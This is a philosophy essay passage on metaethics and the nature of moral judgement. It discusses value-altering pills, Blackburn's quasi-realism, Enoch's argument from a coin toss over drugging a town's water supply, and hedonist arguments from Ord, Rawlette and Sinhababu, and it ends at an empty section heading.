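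One of Yudkowsky's readers, Tom McCabe, raised a very similar case, in which the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogrammed everyone to like murder, including being murdered. He asked whether a machine built to do what is right should change everyone back, stop the murders by force even though this would upset everybody, or adopt the new values and create more people so that there could be more murders. Another reader wanted the machine to change them back, and said he wasn't going to start taking the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe warned him against this attitude. He asked whether the reader, if he had been born in 1800 and travelled to the present, would have refused to listen to our arguments against slavery because they came from people with the wrong values.

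A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly reply that what counts as right for a man in 1800 depends on how he would respond to arguments as well as on his current opinions. If good arguments would have turned him against slavery, then slavery was already wrong in his sense of the word. The Dark Lords didn't use arguments, so the murder-lovers haven't discovered anything. But this reply works only for people whom arguments could have persuaded. If a slave-owner would have kept his opinion however much he learned and reflected, the theory implies that slavery wasn't wrong in his sense of the word. We can still call it wrong in our sense, but most opponents of slavery thought they were saying something stronger.

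This was a pressing problem for the American philosopher David Lewis. In his 1989 essay *Dispositional theories of value*, he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. It seems to follow that if our dispositions had been different, different things would have been valuable. We could avoid this conclusion by adding "as we actually are" to the definition, but Lewis doubted that this helped much, because he thought it made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

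This seems right. If someone fears that a dollar is losing its value, promising him that a dollar will always be worth a dollar won't reassure him. His fear is reasonable, even though he can't state it if he has to measure everything in dollars. The person troubled by the pill may likewise worry that our verdict on the doctor rests only on an accident of our psychology. She can't find out whether it does from a rule about how to use the word "wrong".

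López de Sa defends an account that he credits mainly to Lewis, and thinks that moral words work like "funny". He grants that many people don't share his intuition about moral words, and that his case ultimately rests on intuitions. Enoch's examples suggest that most people would reject the comparison. They can imagine no longer laughing at *The Simpsons* without thinking that they would be making a mistake, but they would think it a mistake to stop objecting to slavery.

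The device has a practical use. The neighbour has to decide before she takes the pill, so she can judge only by the attitudes she has then. The pill would make her approve of something that is wrong by those attitudes, which gives her a good reason to refuse it. Likewise, the guilty doctor can't excuse himself by planning to feel differently later.

### Whose question counts

Allan Crossman, one of Yudkowsky's readers, objected that Yudkowsky's position was really moral relativism. Crossman accepted that whether an act satisfies a particular person's set of concerns is an objective fact. But he argued that there is no objective way to show that one set is more correct than another, except by the standards of the sets themselves. Yudkowsky had written that everyone who isn't a relativist knows that morality isn't just a matter of asking "How can I do whatever I want?" Crossman pointed out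 that relativists needn't see morality that way either. A relativist can care deeply about other people and still believe that no universal standard supports him.

Another reader answered that, according to Yudkowsky, all human beings share the same concerns. If so, we could say that a torturer is mistaken by his own standards as well as ours. But this is a bold claim about psychology, and the pill would make it false. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses the same difficulty for theories like Lewis's. If a value is whatever tends to produce a certain response in us, and we respond differently from one another, then it seems that either nothing is a value or different things are values for different people.

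Ord asked what determines each person's question. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would be convinced by certain arguments to value everyone's equally, and asked whether her question is what would maximise her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to where the arguments would lead her. It therefore matters which influences count as arguments. He thought learning a new fact was an acceptable way to change someone's values and giving her a drug was not, but he admitted that these were his own moral judgements.

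The distinction between influencing people with facts and influencing them with drugs proved hard to maintain. One reader pointed out that a clever machine could manipulate people using only true statements, and that people's conclusions might depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that he would trust some machines to give him drugs but wouldn't trust others to tell him true facts. His test therefore seems to be whether he approves of an influence by his present standards, but people who have taken the pill may well approve of it by theirs.

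Ord also asked about changes that happen in stages. Suppose you approve now of the outlook you will have next year, and next year you will approve of the outlook you will have the year after, but you don't approve now of that final outlook. "Did two good changes make a bad change?" he asked. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. That is a good answer about the Greeks, but the officials who offered the woman a hundred weak doses could say the same thing, since she approved of each dose when she took it and would at the start have been horrified by the final result. Yudkowsky needs more than approval at each stage to call one series progress and the other corruption.

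The view is still useful, because if each of us is asking a fixed question, we can be wrong, change our minds for good reasons and refuse the pill. But it gives us no way to show that people asking a different question ought to ask ours. Arbital openly gives up the requirement that a valid moral argument be able to persuade any mind. That requirement matters most for the man who would drug others and doesn't care whether it is right. The pill raises a milder worry, because those who take it do care about doing right but mean something different by "right".

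### Blackburn on what makes it wrong

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn accepts that moral judgements come from our feelings and attitudes, but thinks the pill doesn't threaten them. As an expressivist, he thinks the neighbour is voicing disapproval, not reporting it, so the argument against simple subjectivism doesn't apply to his view.

He still has to explain what she means by "it would be wrong even if we all approved". Blackburn treats this as another moral judgement. In his view, she is imagining a world where people drug each other and everyone is pleased about it, and she disapproves of the drugging. She uses her own attitudes, since she has no others, but her judgement doesn't depend on whether those people share them. She objects that the doctor deceived a man and never asked him, which is just as true in the imagined world.

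In one of Blackburn's examples, parents neglect their children in a society that admires harsh parents. He thinks the admiration doesn't excuse the neglect and makes the situation worse. In his view, the neglect is wrong because nobody meets the children's needs, just as kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. Blackburn would say that anyone who thinks the neglect would be fine if everyone admired it is making a moral mistake, because they are treating the admiration as more important than the children.

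In other cases, whether an act is wrong does depend on people's attitudes. Blackburn imagines a community where it is insulting to give a present in return for a present. It would be wrong to do so there, but only because people would take offence. On his view, Enoch's "what if" test helps us find out what we think matters. We think offence matters in the case of the present, and approval doesn't matter in the case of the neglected child.

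Critics often accuse expressivists of making our duties depend on our feelings, and Blackburn thinks that the accusation comes from running together different claims. Applied to the doctor, they would be:

- If we had lacked these attitudes, we wouldn't have condemned him.
- If he lacks them, he is more likely to drug somebody.
- If he lacks them, he does nothing wrong.

Blackburn would accept the first two and reject the last. He thinks people slide from one claim to another because they use vague phrases such as "based on". Our habit of making moral judgements is based on our feelings, but a parent's duty is based on what the child needs. Similarly, you still owe your debts after you stop caring about them.

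The philosopher Christopher Peacocke used something like the table of attitudes and worlds against Blackburn. He argued that if moral judgements express attitudes, Blackburn must admit that causing avoidable pain isn't wrong in worlds where people don't mind it. Blackburn replied that the entries in such a table only describe how various people would judge various situations, and that an entry becomes a verdict only when someone endorses it. We can report that people who have taken the pill would see nothing wrong in what the doctor did, and add that they are mistaken.

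Blackburn allows some standards to shift with the people who use them. One chemical tastes bitter to some people and bland to others. If those who find it bitter died out, many of us would be willing to say that it had become bland, because people who taste it differently aren't making a mistake. Blackburn sees no reason to treat cruelty the same way. He thinks people who approve of it have worse attitudes, so we shouldn't trust their judgement.

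### Whether this only imitates independence

Blackburn calls his approach quasi-realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes as a programme rather than a position. The quasi-realist starts without any independent moral facts and tries to earn the right to talk much as realists do. Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* is a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. The realist begins by saying that the most obvious thing about ethics is that some views are right.

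Realists suspect that a quasi-realist only imitates them. People who have taken the pill can copy everything Blackburn says. They can call the drugging right, add that it would have been right even if everyone had disapproved, and explain that it is right because it makes people content. They can also condemn our attitudes and say that those attitudes make us bad judges. If we ask Blackburn why we are correct and they are not, he will mention the deception and the lack of consent. But his claim that these matter more than contentment is another moral judgement, and it expresses another attitude that the pill removes.

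Blackburn can reply that realists can't do any better. A realist who has taken the pill will be just as sure that the moral facts are on his side, and when we ask what makes him correct, he too has to mention contentment and consent. Nobody can settle the question without making moral judgements, and Blackburn sees no need to try. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects realism to help us find out who is right. But the realist can answer that he claims only that one of the two groups is in fact mistaken, whether or not anybody can tell which. He wants to know whether Blackburn believes this too, or only has a way of saying it without believing it.

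Lewis turned this suspicion into a puzzle, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses. The quasi-realist wants to agree with the realist's claims, but he also believes that moral thinking is a projection of our feelings, which a realist typically denies. He can't agree with everything the realist says without giving up the theory that led him to quasi-realism, and if he agrees with only some of it, he needs a principled place to stop, which is hard to find. One way out is to treat him as speaking within a fiction, so that "it would be wrong even if we approved" is true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true.

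Blackburn rejects this description of his view, and it does seem wrong about the neighbour. She isn't pretending when she condemns the doctor, and she might go to some trouble to stop him. But the puzzle shows that the expressivist has to choose his words carefully when he moves from making moral judgements to explaining what they are.

The realist and Blackburn would both tell the neighbour not to take the pill and to stop other people taking it if she can. Both would add that if everyone took it, everyone would be wrong about the doctor. The realist thinks they would have a fact wrong, and that it would still be a fact even with nobody left who could recognise it. Blackburn can call it a mistake too, but in doing so he expresses the disapproval of someone who hasn't taken the pill.

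## Two officials who disagree about drugging the water supply

A realist and an expressivist can say almost the same things about the doctor, and both can refuse the pill. Enoch thinks their theories still differ in practice, because they have different implications for how people should settle a moral disagreement when they have to act together. He made this argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and again in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011).

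Suppose two officials run the water supply of a town with 10,000 residents, and both must approve any change to what goes into it. The health officer wants to add a tasteless drug that would keep everyone content for as long as they drank the water. The engineer objects. They agree that the drug is safe, that it works, and that the residents would never notice. After a week of arguing, neither has persuaded the other, so the health officer suggests they toss a coin to decide.

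Most people would think the engineer is entitled to refuse. Enoch claims she couldn't be if her objection were only a preference.

### The argument from the coin toss

Enoch begins with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to see a film and the other to play tennis. They could toss a coin or take turns, but it would be wrong for either to insist, since he would be treating his own preference as more important just because it was his. In Marshall's interview with him, *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch imagines two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so perhaps they should order strawberry, the second choice of both.

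Disagreements about facts are different. In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder repeat Enoch's example of two people defusing a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other wants to cut the blue one, which would set the bomb off. Nobody thinks the first person should agree to decide by tossing a coin.

Enoch then asks which of these a moral disagreement resembles. *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality* (Mancuso, 2017) describes Enoch's main case, in which two people must choose how to test a new medicine. One method is cheap but causes animals serious pain, while the other costs more and uses no animals. Enoch thinks the person who objects to the pain may stand her ground, as she could in an argument about the bomb.

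Applied to the water supply, the argument goes like this:

1. When two people have to act together and disagree only because their preferences differ, each should accept an impartial procedure, such as a coin toss.
2. If moral judgements are just preferences, the officials disagree only because their preferences differ.
3. So if moral judgements are just preferences, the engineer should accept the coin toss.
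4. She doesn't have to accept it.
5. So moral judgements are not just preferences.

Enoch first uses the argument against what he calls "Caricaturized Subjectivism", the view that a moral judgement reports a preference exactly like a preference for tennis. Nobody holds this view, but he thinks expressivists and more sophisticated subjectivists face the same problem.

He also thinks that arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not like arguing about chocolate, and he could have made a simpler argument from that. But a feeling can mislead us about what we are doing. The coin toss gives him a different kind of evidence, since premises 1 and 4 are moral claims about how people may treat each other, and many people with no view about the nature of morality would accept both.

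Enoch admits that the first premise has exceptions, perhaps more of them than ordinary instances, and that he can't say exactly where it holds. *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, points out that a subjectivist can then look for moral disagreements among the exceptions. Enoch also limits the fourth premise. Someone may stand her ground only if the disagreement itself doesn't undermine her reasons for thinking she is right, and only if refusing to compromise won't have seriously bad consequences.

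The engineer seems to meet both conditions, but small changes to the story could alter that. If every thoughtful colleague she consulted sided with the health officer, she might have to doubt her own judgement. If he could add the drug without her signature, she would be sensible to accept a coin toss, which would give her an even chance of stopping him. She would be accepting it because she had no better option, without conceding that his view deserved as much weight as hers.

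### Whether clashing preferences call for a coin

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt the contrast between facts and preferences. People's preferences often clash without anyone owing anyone a compromise. If you own two watches and I want both, you don't have to give me one. If I want you to eat dog food and you prefer Brussels sprouts, you needn't mix the two. If you want more stars in the sky and I like the sky as it is, neither of us has to become neutral about the stars.

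Manne and Sobel suspect that the friends should compromise because each wants the other's company more than the film or the tennis. A moral disagreement with the same structure also seems to call for a coin toss. Suppose two rescuers agree that saving a child matters most, and they can do it only together. Each thinks a different method would be slightly better morally, and arguing hasn't settled it. They should obviously toss a coin and save the child.

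According to Manne and Sobel, Enoch answers that there is always some pressure to compromise between preferences, but stronger considerations often hide it. Such pressure is hard to see in the case of the stars. The principle becomes much more plausible if he limits it to people who need to cooperate, but then he has compared moral disagreements with only a small group of clashes between preferences. The other clashes might resemble moral disagreements quite closely.

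Manne and Sobel suggest instead that people may stand their ground when it is especially important that they get their way, whether or not the disagreement is moral. They test this with pairs of cases. In one pair, two friends want to spend the afternoon volunteering, but disagree about whether it would be morally better to help an amateur film society or a charity that teaches tennis to troubled teenagers. Insisting seems just as unreasonable here as it would if they were only choosing how to enjoy themselves. In another pair, Jack wants to add shrimp to the meals he shares with his wife Jill. She can refuse whether she thinks eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting, because being able to refuse a food matters more than being able to eat whatever you like.

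Suppose the engineer has no moral objection to the drug, but she drinks the town's water and would like to keep her bad moods. She could still refuse to have what she swallows decided by a coin toss. Now suppose the officials have dropped the drug and are deciding where to put a drinking fountain. He thinks it would do slightly more good in the park, and she thinks it would be slightly fairer to put it by the school. This is a moral disagreement, but a coin toss would be a fine way to settle it.

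So her refusal to toss a coin over the drug doesn't show that her objection is more than a preference, because she could refuse because of a preference alone. Enoch's example of an experiment on animals supports his argument better than the water supply does in this respect, since neither of the people choosing the method will undergo it.

But "important" could mean important to the engineer, in which case the health officer's own view may matter just as much to him. Perhaps he watched his mother suffer from depression for thirty years and wants above all to spare other people the same. It could also mean important no matter who cares about it. The crude subjectivist can't appeal to that sense, because he thinks the engineer can only be reporting how much she minds. Manne and Sobel accept that this may be fatal to the crude view. But they add that many expressivists say they can explain this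 kind of importance, and that Enoch's argument doesn't help to answer whether they can, which is a basic question about expressivism.

### Concerns that people shouldn't have to toss for

Expressivists can also reject the second premise by saying that moral attitudes differ in kind from a liking for tennis. Enoch expected this reply and thought it was ad hoc. He says that everyone already agrees we should treat moral disagreements differently, and that calling moral attitudes special repeats this without explaining it.

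Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, answers that the difference is psychological. Moral attitudes are often what he calls "serious negotiating concerns". A concern is serious if the person endorses it on reflection, resists losing it, and cares a lot about acting on it. It is a negotiating concern if she hopes other people will come to share it and tends to try to persuade them. An environmentalist's concern for wilderness is a typical example. The friend who prefers tennis may love the game, but he doesn't mind if other people never play it.

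Sinclair thinks people don't have to give up a concern like this just because someone else has a conflicting one. He imagines two countries that both claim an island in the river between them. The island is central to each country's idea of itself, and there is no fact about which has the better claim. Both could reasonably refuse to settle the matter by a coin toss, even while recognising that the other's attachment matters just as much as their own. Holding out may also help them find a better solution, such as sharing the island.

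This works well for the engineer. Her objection to drugging people without asking is more than a passing taste, and she would like the health officer to share it. Holding out could lead to a better solution here too, since the town could offer the drug free at a pharmacy to anyone who wanted it. That should satisfy the health officer if he only wants residents to have access to the drug. If he still wants it in the water, the officials have learned that they disagree about whether people may refuse it.

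But Sinclair's explanation allows both officials to refuse to give way, and the outcome then depends on whether the drug is already in the water. It isn't yet, so a deadlock keeps it out. If a previous official had added it years ago, the engineer would need the health officer's signature to remove it, and a deadlock would keep everyone drugged, even though both officials' concerns would be just as strong as they are now.

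Another of Enoch's examples is harder for Sinclair. Two people have to decide on something together, and one of the options would cause a dog serious pain. The person who favours that option might be a fanatic who endorses his view on reflection, builds his life around it and hopes to convert everybody. Most of us don't think that this gives him even a limited permission to insist. An expressivist can agree and condemn what the fanatic wants, but then who may insist depends on what the concern is about, not just on its psychological strength.

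Björnsson and Francén Olinder focus more on content. They start from the idea that someone who thinks an act is right already thinks it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. When the friends disagree about tennis, a coin toss takes account of both friends' preferences. But when the engineer judges that drugging the water would be wrong, she has already considered what everyone wants, including the health officer. If she then tossed a coin, she would be treating her conclusion as one more preference to be weighed.

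They think an expressivist can explain why moral attitudes work like this. Perhaps the purpose of these attitudes is to help people cooperate when their wishes conflict. If so, they would favor compromise about films, but they couldn't help us cooperate if we abandoned them whenever someone disagreed. This is a plausible answer to the charge that the difference is ad hoc. It doesn't show that the engineer has weighed everyone's wishes correctly, and the health officer will say that he has weighed them better.

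### What impartiality requires of the engineer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people use "impartial" for several different kinds of choice and conduct. Under Enoch's principle, impartiality is a matter of procedure, so someone who won't toss a coin to decide between her preference and another person's is being partial to her own.

A subjectivist can say that impartiality depends on what a person is trying to achieve. Suppose the engineer secretly owns a company that sells bottled water, and hopes the rumour of a drug will bring her customers. She would be partial even if she offered to toss a coin. But if she wants nobody in the town to be drugged without their knowledge, whether or not she lives there, her preference doesn't favour her. A father who saves his own child from drowning while other children are in the water is partial in a way she isn't.

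Enoch would object that it is still her preference, and that she is imposing it on the health officer. The subjectivist can reply that she isn't opposing the drug to get what she wants. If you asked for her reasons, she would talk about the residents, not herself. Her preference explains why she cares about those reasons, but it isn't one of them. Similarly, someone who pulls a stranger out of a river wants to save him, but does it because he is drowning, not to satisfy a desire.

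This seems a good defence of her character, but the health officer can use it too, because his preference that everyone be content is just as general as hers. So if impartiality depends on what people aim at, both officials can be impartial and still refuse the coin. We also need to limit those aims, because a man who wanted everyone to suffer equally, himself included, would not be favouring himself either. The subjectivist could require that people aim at everyone's well-being. But then she has to say why that aim is better than its opposite, and on her own theory the answer will rest on further preferences.

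Woods (2018), in *Footing the Cost (of Normative Subjectivism)*, thinks subjectivists can accept this calmly. Someone can believe that her moral standards come from her community's conventions and still use them to judge people who don't accept them. She needn't treat all moral outlooks as equally good, because she judges them by her own. Woods adds that such a person's moral beliefs give her strong evidence that someone who disagrees with her is mistaken.

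On this view, the engineer can refuse the coin toss with a clear conscience. But her refusal is justified only by her own standards, and people who had taken the approval pill could condemn it by theirs. Most people mean something stronger when they say she doesn't have to toss the coin.

### The residents' preferences

The health officer's proposal has a more obvious fault, which is that he and the engineer aren't the only people with preferences about the water. Suppose 7,000 of the residents would hate to have a drug in it and 3,000 would welcome one. Tossing a coin would give the two sides equal chances only because one official happens to agree with each. A procedure that took everybody's preferences seriously would have to count the residents on each side.

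Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, makes the same point about a stray dog that one person wants to look after and another wants to torture. The would-be torturer has a fairly weak interest in getting his way, while his companion has an interest too and the dog has an extremely strong one. A truly impartial person would therefore side with the dog, so the companion, who is speaking for an animal that can't speak for itself, can stand firm without denying that all preferences count.

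Enoch had answered a similar suggestion in a footnote. If impartiality means weighing everyone's preferences, the torturer's view would give us some reason to torture the dog, though not enough. Enoch thinks it gives us no reason at all. Sepielli replies that everybody can matter without all their preferences mattering, and that many philosophers would give little or no weight to tastes as offensive as this one. The health officer's case is easier because he isn't cruel. We can give his hopes for the town some weight and still think the residents' objections outweigh them.

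With 7,000 of the residents on her side, the engineer could rest her case on their preferences alone. She wouldn't need any moral truth beyond the principle Enoch used in his first premise. If that principle requires her to be impartial towards the health officer, it would be very strange if it allowed both of them to ignore 10,000 other people.

But if 7,000 residents wanted the drug and 3,000 didn't, and they all felt equally strongly, the engineer would have to sign. She could appeal to the minority's rights, as the woman who refused the wire could against her thousand neighbours, but then she would no longer be relying on preferences alone. If all 10,000 wanted the drug, she could not object on any resident's behalf. She might still think it a pity, but to justify that view she would need a standard like the one perfectionists use against the World State.

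The health officer might also deny that the residents' wishes matter. He could say that only how their lives feel matters, and that people who have never been content are in no position to judge. The officials would then disagree about whether to count preferences at all. The engineer can't settle this by counting the residents' preferences, since the health officer will ask why he should accept the result. If her belief that those preferences count is itself just a preference, Enoch can ask whether the two of them should toss a coin about that. So the residents' preferences give her an excellent reason to refuse the original coin toss, but she still has to defend a moral claim that the health officer rejects.

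### What people believe about moral truth

Philosophers often assume that most people treat morality as objective. Mancuso points out that this is disputed, and psychologists have tried to test it.

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people statements about facts, morality, social conventions and tastes. They asked whether each statement was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told people that someone disagreed with them, and asked whether that person had to be mistaken or whether neither of them might be. On the whole, people treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and as clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers varied a great deal between moral issues. They were much more likely to see an objective truth about robbing a bank than about abortion, even though many had strong opinions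 about abortion.

Whether people think one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong also depends on who is disagreeing. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues reported in 2011 that people were fairly inclined to think so when the other person came from their own culture, less inclined when that person belonged to an isolated tribe, and less still when it was an extraterrestrial with a quite different way of life.

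Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright thought that earlier surveys had asked misleading questions and left out some of the possible views. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they tried to avoid these problems with a new design, and got nearly the opposite result. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and those that prevail in their culture. In the same year, Lance Bush and David Moss argued in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most people don't interpret such questions as researchers intend. Someone who says that two people could both be right about the drug may only mean that the question is hard, or that we should be polite to people who disagree.

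Given these results, it would be rash to say whether ordinary people are realists. Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether moral truths are objective, because people can be mistaken about the status of their own claims. Everyone could believe in objective moral truths and be wrong, as Enoch admits, and universal disbelief wouldn't show that there were none. A child can use numbers correctly with a silly view of what numbers are, or no view at all.

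Surveys could matter more to Enoch's argument if they asked people whether the engineer may refuse a coin toss, since he relies on the judgement that this is permissible. Someone who ticks "it depends on your culture" might still be outraged if an official tossed a coin to decide whether to drug her drinking water. Her outrage would suggest that her theory doesn't fit how she treats moral disagreements. Manne and Sobel would want the researchers to ask about the drinking fountain as well, to find out whether people refuse a coin toss because an issue is moral or because a lot depends on it.

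### Which official may refuse the coin

If Enoch's argument is sound, the engineer's verdict on the drug is not just a preference, and its truth doesn't depend on whether she or anyone else approves. That would rule out the simplest kinds of subjectivism and perhaps some more complex ones. Enoch himself says the argument is better understood as an argument against making moral truths depend on our responses than as an argument that there are any moral truths. An error theorist can reject the argument by denying the fourth premise, because if no moral claims are true, it isn't true that the engineer is morally entitled to refuse. He must also deny that refusing would be wrong, so he has no reason to recommend the coin.

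The health officer might say that their deadlock shows there is no truth for them to find. Enoch would disagree, because people also argue endlessly about the causes of global warming, and nobody concludes that it has no causes. Self-interest can also keep a moral argument going, which Enoch suggests may be why poor people tend to believe in the welfare state and rich people in property rights. If the drug would make the health officer's job much easier, the engineer has some reason to be suspicious of how obvious the case for using it seems to the health officer.

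But the argument doesn't show that she is right. We agreed that she could refuse the coin toss because most of us already think it wrong to drug people without asking. A health officer who thinks it wrong to leave thousands of people miserable when he could easily help them will think that he may refuse instead. In Enoch's disagreements about facts, the person who may stand her ground is right and has better reasons for her belief. If moral disagreements work in the same way, the engineer can't know that she is entitled to refuse without first knowing that drugging the water is wrong. And if the health officer is right, he should never have offered to toss a coin.

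## The hedonist who says moral truth favours the drug

The health officer may be right. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, one of them could be that people are better off with the drug, or even that we ought to give it to them. The neighbour would then be mistaken about the doctor, however many people agreed with her. Some hedonists believe that moral truth supports their view.

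### The happiness pill

Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) describes his conversation with Greg Stock, a futurist who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock told him the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky answered that in that case he would make sure never to take one. Each man's attitude surprised the other.

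Yudkowsky doesn't value art that nobody ever sees, such as a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room. He thinks a discovery also needs someone to enjoy it, but that the joy is worth less if nobody has discovered anything. He also cares whether people become happy by their own efforts, and would object to someone secretly arranging their happiness, as the doctor with the coffee did, even if they never found out.

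Ord replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had explained what he would do but not what he should do. Ord agreed that people, himself included, aim at things other than happiness. But he thought that what makes a person's life go well is a separate question, and his answer was happiness, broadly understood. So a man might fight to avoid the pill even though his life would go better if someone slipped it into his drink. Ord saw no contradiction in saying that the man wouldn't take the pill, because of how his mind works, and that he should, because it would improve his life. He set aside the good that real discoveries do for other people.

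If Ord is right, the pill would be good for the man even if he never came to want it and everyone disapproved of it. Ord's claim goes as far beyond a preference as the neighbour's does, and it favours the drug. But it doesn't yet excuse the doctor, because someone can have every right to refuse a pill that would be good for them.

When a reader asked for his reasons, Ord gave three:

- Almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happy, and if we ask whether we would still want it without the happiness, we find that we wouldn't.
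- Our lives can't go better or worse because of things that never affect our minds, such as what somebody else does behind closed doors.
- Theories that count preferences count too many. Ord and his wife each want the other's life to go well, and he asked whether they should therefore count twice as much as single people. Other preferences rest on false beliefs, such as wanting a Ferrari because it is safer. He thought that ruling out all the unsuitable ones would lead us back to hedonism.

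Yudkowsky could agree that we wouldn't want most things without the happiness. A discovery may need someone to enjoy it without the enjoyment being all that matters, just as bread needs flour but isn't only flour. Anyone who thinks the deceived businessman's life went badly will deny that only things that affect our minds can matter. Parfit excluded preferences about strangers without becoming a hedonist. Ord himself said he wasn't completely convinced of hedonism, though he found it far more convincing than any rival view.

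Ord thought the most ethical life was the one that produced the most happiness overall. Another reader said the most efficient way to do that might be to keep everyone wired up in vats, or to fill the universe with computers running one ecstatic mind over and over. The reader was sure that nobody wants this, but asked whether we *should* want it. A hedonist who separates what we would want from what we should want can't answer just by agreeing that nobody wants it.

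### Rawlette's argument from how pleasure feels

Ord's reasons were fairly informal. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, tries to show that we can observe moral truth directly. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To call something intrinsically good is to say that it is good because of what it is like in itself, apart from anything it leads to.
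2. Pleasant experiences share a quality that we can describe accurately only as "good", and unpleasant ones share a quality that we can describe only as "bad".
3. Our ideas of intrinsic good and bad come from these qualities. Someone who had never felt either might still pursue things, but wouldn't know what it would be for something to justify pursuing it.
4. So "intrinsically good" means having the quality that pleasant experiences share.
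5. So one state of affairs is intrinsically better than another if it contains a better balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, whatever anyone thinks about it.

To support the second step, she imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. He writes down the colours, sounds and smells, but he can't describe the two remaining qualities without calling one good and the other bad.

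The usual objection comes from Moore. "Is pleasure pleasant?" is a silly question, but "Is pleasure good?" isn't, so "pleasant" and "good" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette answers that the second question sounds sensible only because "good" can also mean useful, or good on the whole. She thinks that if somebody earnestly told us pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether he was talking about the same feelings. She accepts that even a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, though being disposed to enjoy torture is terrible.

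Other philosophers think pain is bad only because of our attitude to it. Korsgaard points out that lying down can help, even though the sensations don't change. Rawlette replies that pain combines a sensation with a feeling of badness, and that morphine can remove the feeling and leave the sensation. She also mentions Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whom leprosy had left unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients who were about to damage a finger or toe, but the patients carried on. When Brand's team tried a painful warning, the patients switched it off. This suggests that nothing motivates us quite like pain, but someone who thinks pain's badness depends on our attitudes could have predicted the same result.

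Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, grants that we know directly how pleasure feels. But he objects that "pleasure feels good" describes an experience, while "we ought to promote pleasure" is a claim about what to do. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can enjoy a hot bath and agree that it feels good. If goodness is something beyond the feeling, then noticing the feeling doesn't reveal it. As far as we can tell from experience, Carlsmith says, the extra property could belong to eating bricks. Rawlette avoids this problem by saying that goodness is the feeling, but then her conclusion depends almost entirely on that definition. The neighbour could accept the definition, agree that the drug gave the man more of this feeling, and still ask why that matters more than asking him first.

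Rawlette also has to explain why the man's pleasure should concern the doctor. She says that when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to, whoever they are. She adds that if no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, it would be odd for our own future pleasures to give us reasons when other people's don't. Her point about pain is convincing, but it is less convincing for pleasure, because a man who is getting along fine doesn't usually think that strangers have a duty to make him happier.

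### Sinhababu's argument from disagreement

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, admits that hedonism conflicts with many of our moral intuitions, but thinks we should distrust the intuitions. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues as follows:

1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. People disagree about morality so widely that a great many moral beliefs must be false.
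3. When error about a subject is that common, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable source.
4. Ordinary moral intuition produces most moral beliefs, so it produces much of the error and isn't reliable.
5. Introspection reliably tells us what our own experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
6. No other source of moral belief has proved reliable.
7. So we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up our other moral beliefs.

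His most vivid example of disagreement is from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills the suitors courting his wife, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu adds slavery, the burning of widows and the many societies that thought genocide was right. He doesn't think we can explain all this by supposing that people shared our values but had their facts wrong. He thinks they often believed convenient falsehoods about women or foreigners because of their moral views.

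In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch concludes that disagreement in itself has almost no weight against moral realism. Sinhababu can accept that, because he thinks there are moral truths and that disagreement shows how bad people are at finding them.

Sinhababu compares our knowledge of pleasure with our knowledge of colour. If you look at a lemon and attend to your experience, you can tell that it is bright. If you attend to a pleasure, he says, you can tell that it is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. People who feel guilty about sex may think its pleasures are bad, but he attributes this to guilt rather than introspection. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* also compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. The telescope had proved reliable for distant objects on earth, so Galileo could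 trust it about Jupiter's moons. Likewise, he argues, introspection is reliable about the volume of a sound, so we can trust it about the goodness of a pleasure.

Carlsmith's objection applies here too. Jupiter's moons are visible objects, like ships on the horizon, so we would expect a telescope to work on both. Brightness and volume are part of how an experience seems to us, but we can't assume the same of a claim about what people ought to bring about.

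Sinhababu's first step is also open to the kind of doubt he raises about other beliefs, because philosophers have argued for centuries about whether morality is objective. He replies that objectivity is part of what moral words mean, and that analysing concepts is a reliable method. But many expressivists have analysed the same words and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Gloor's objections

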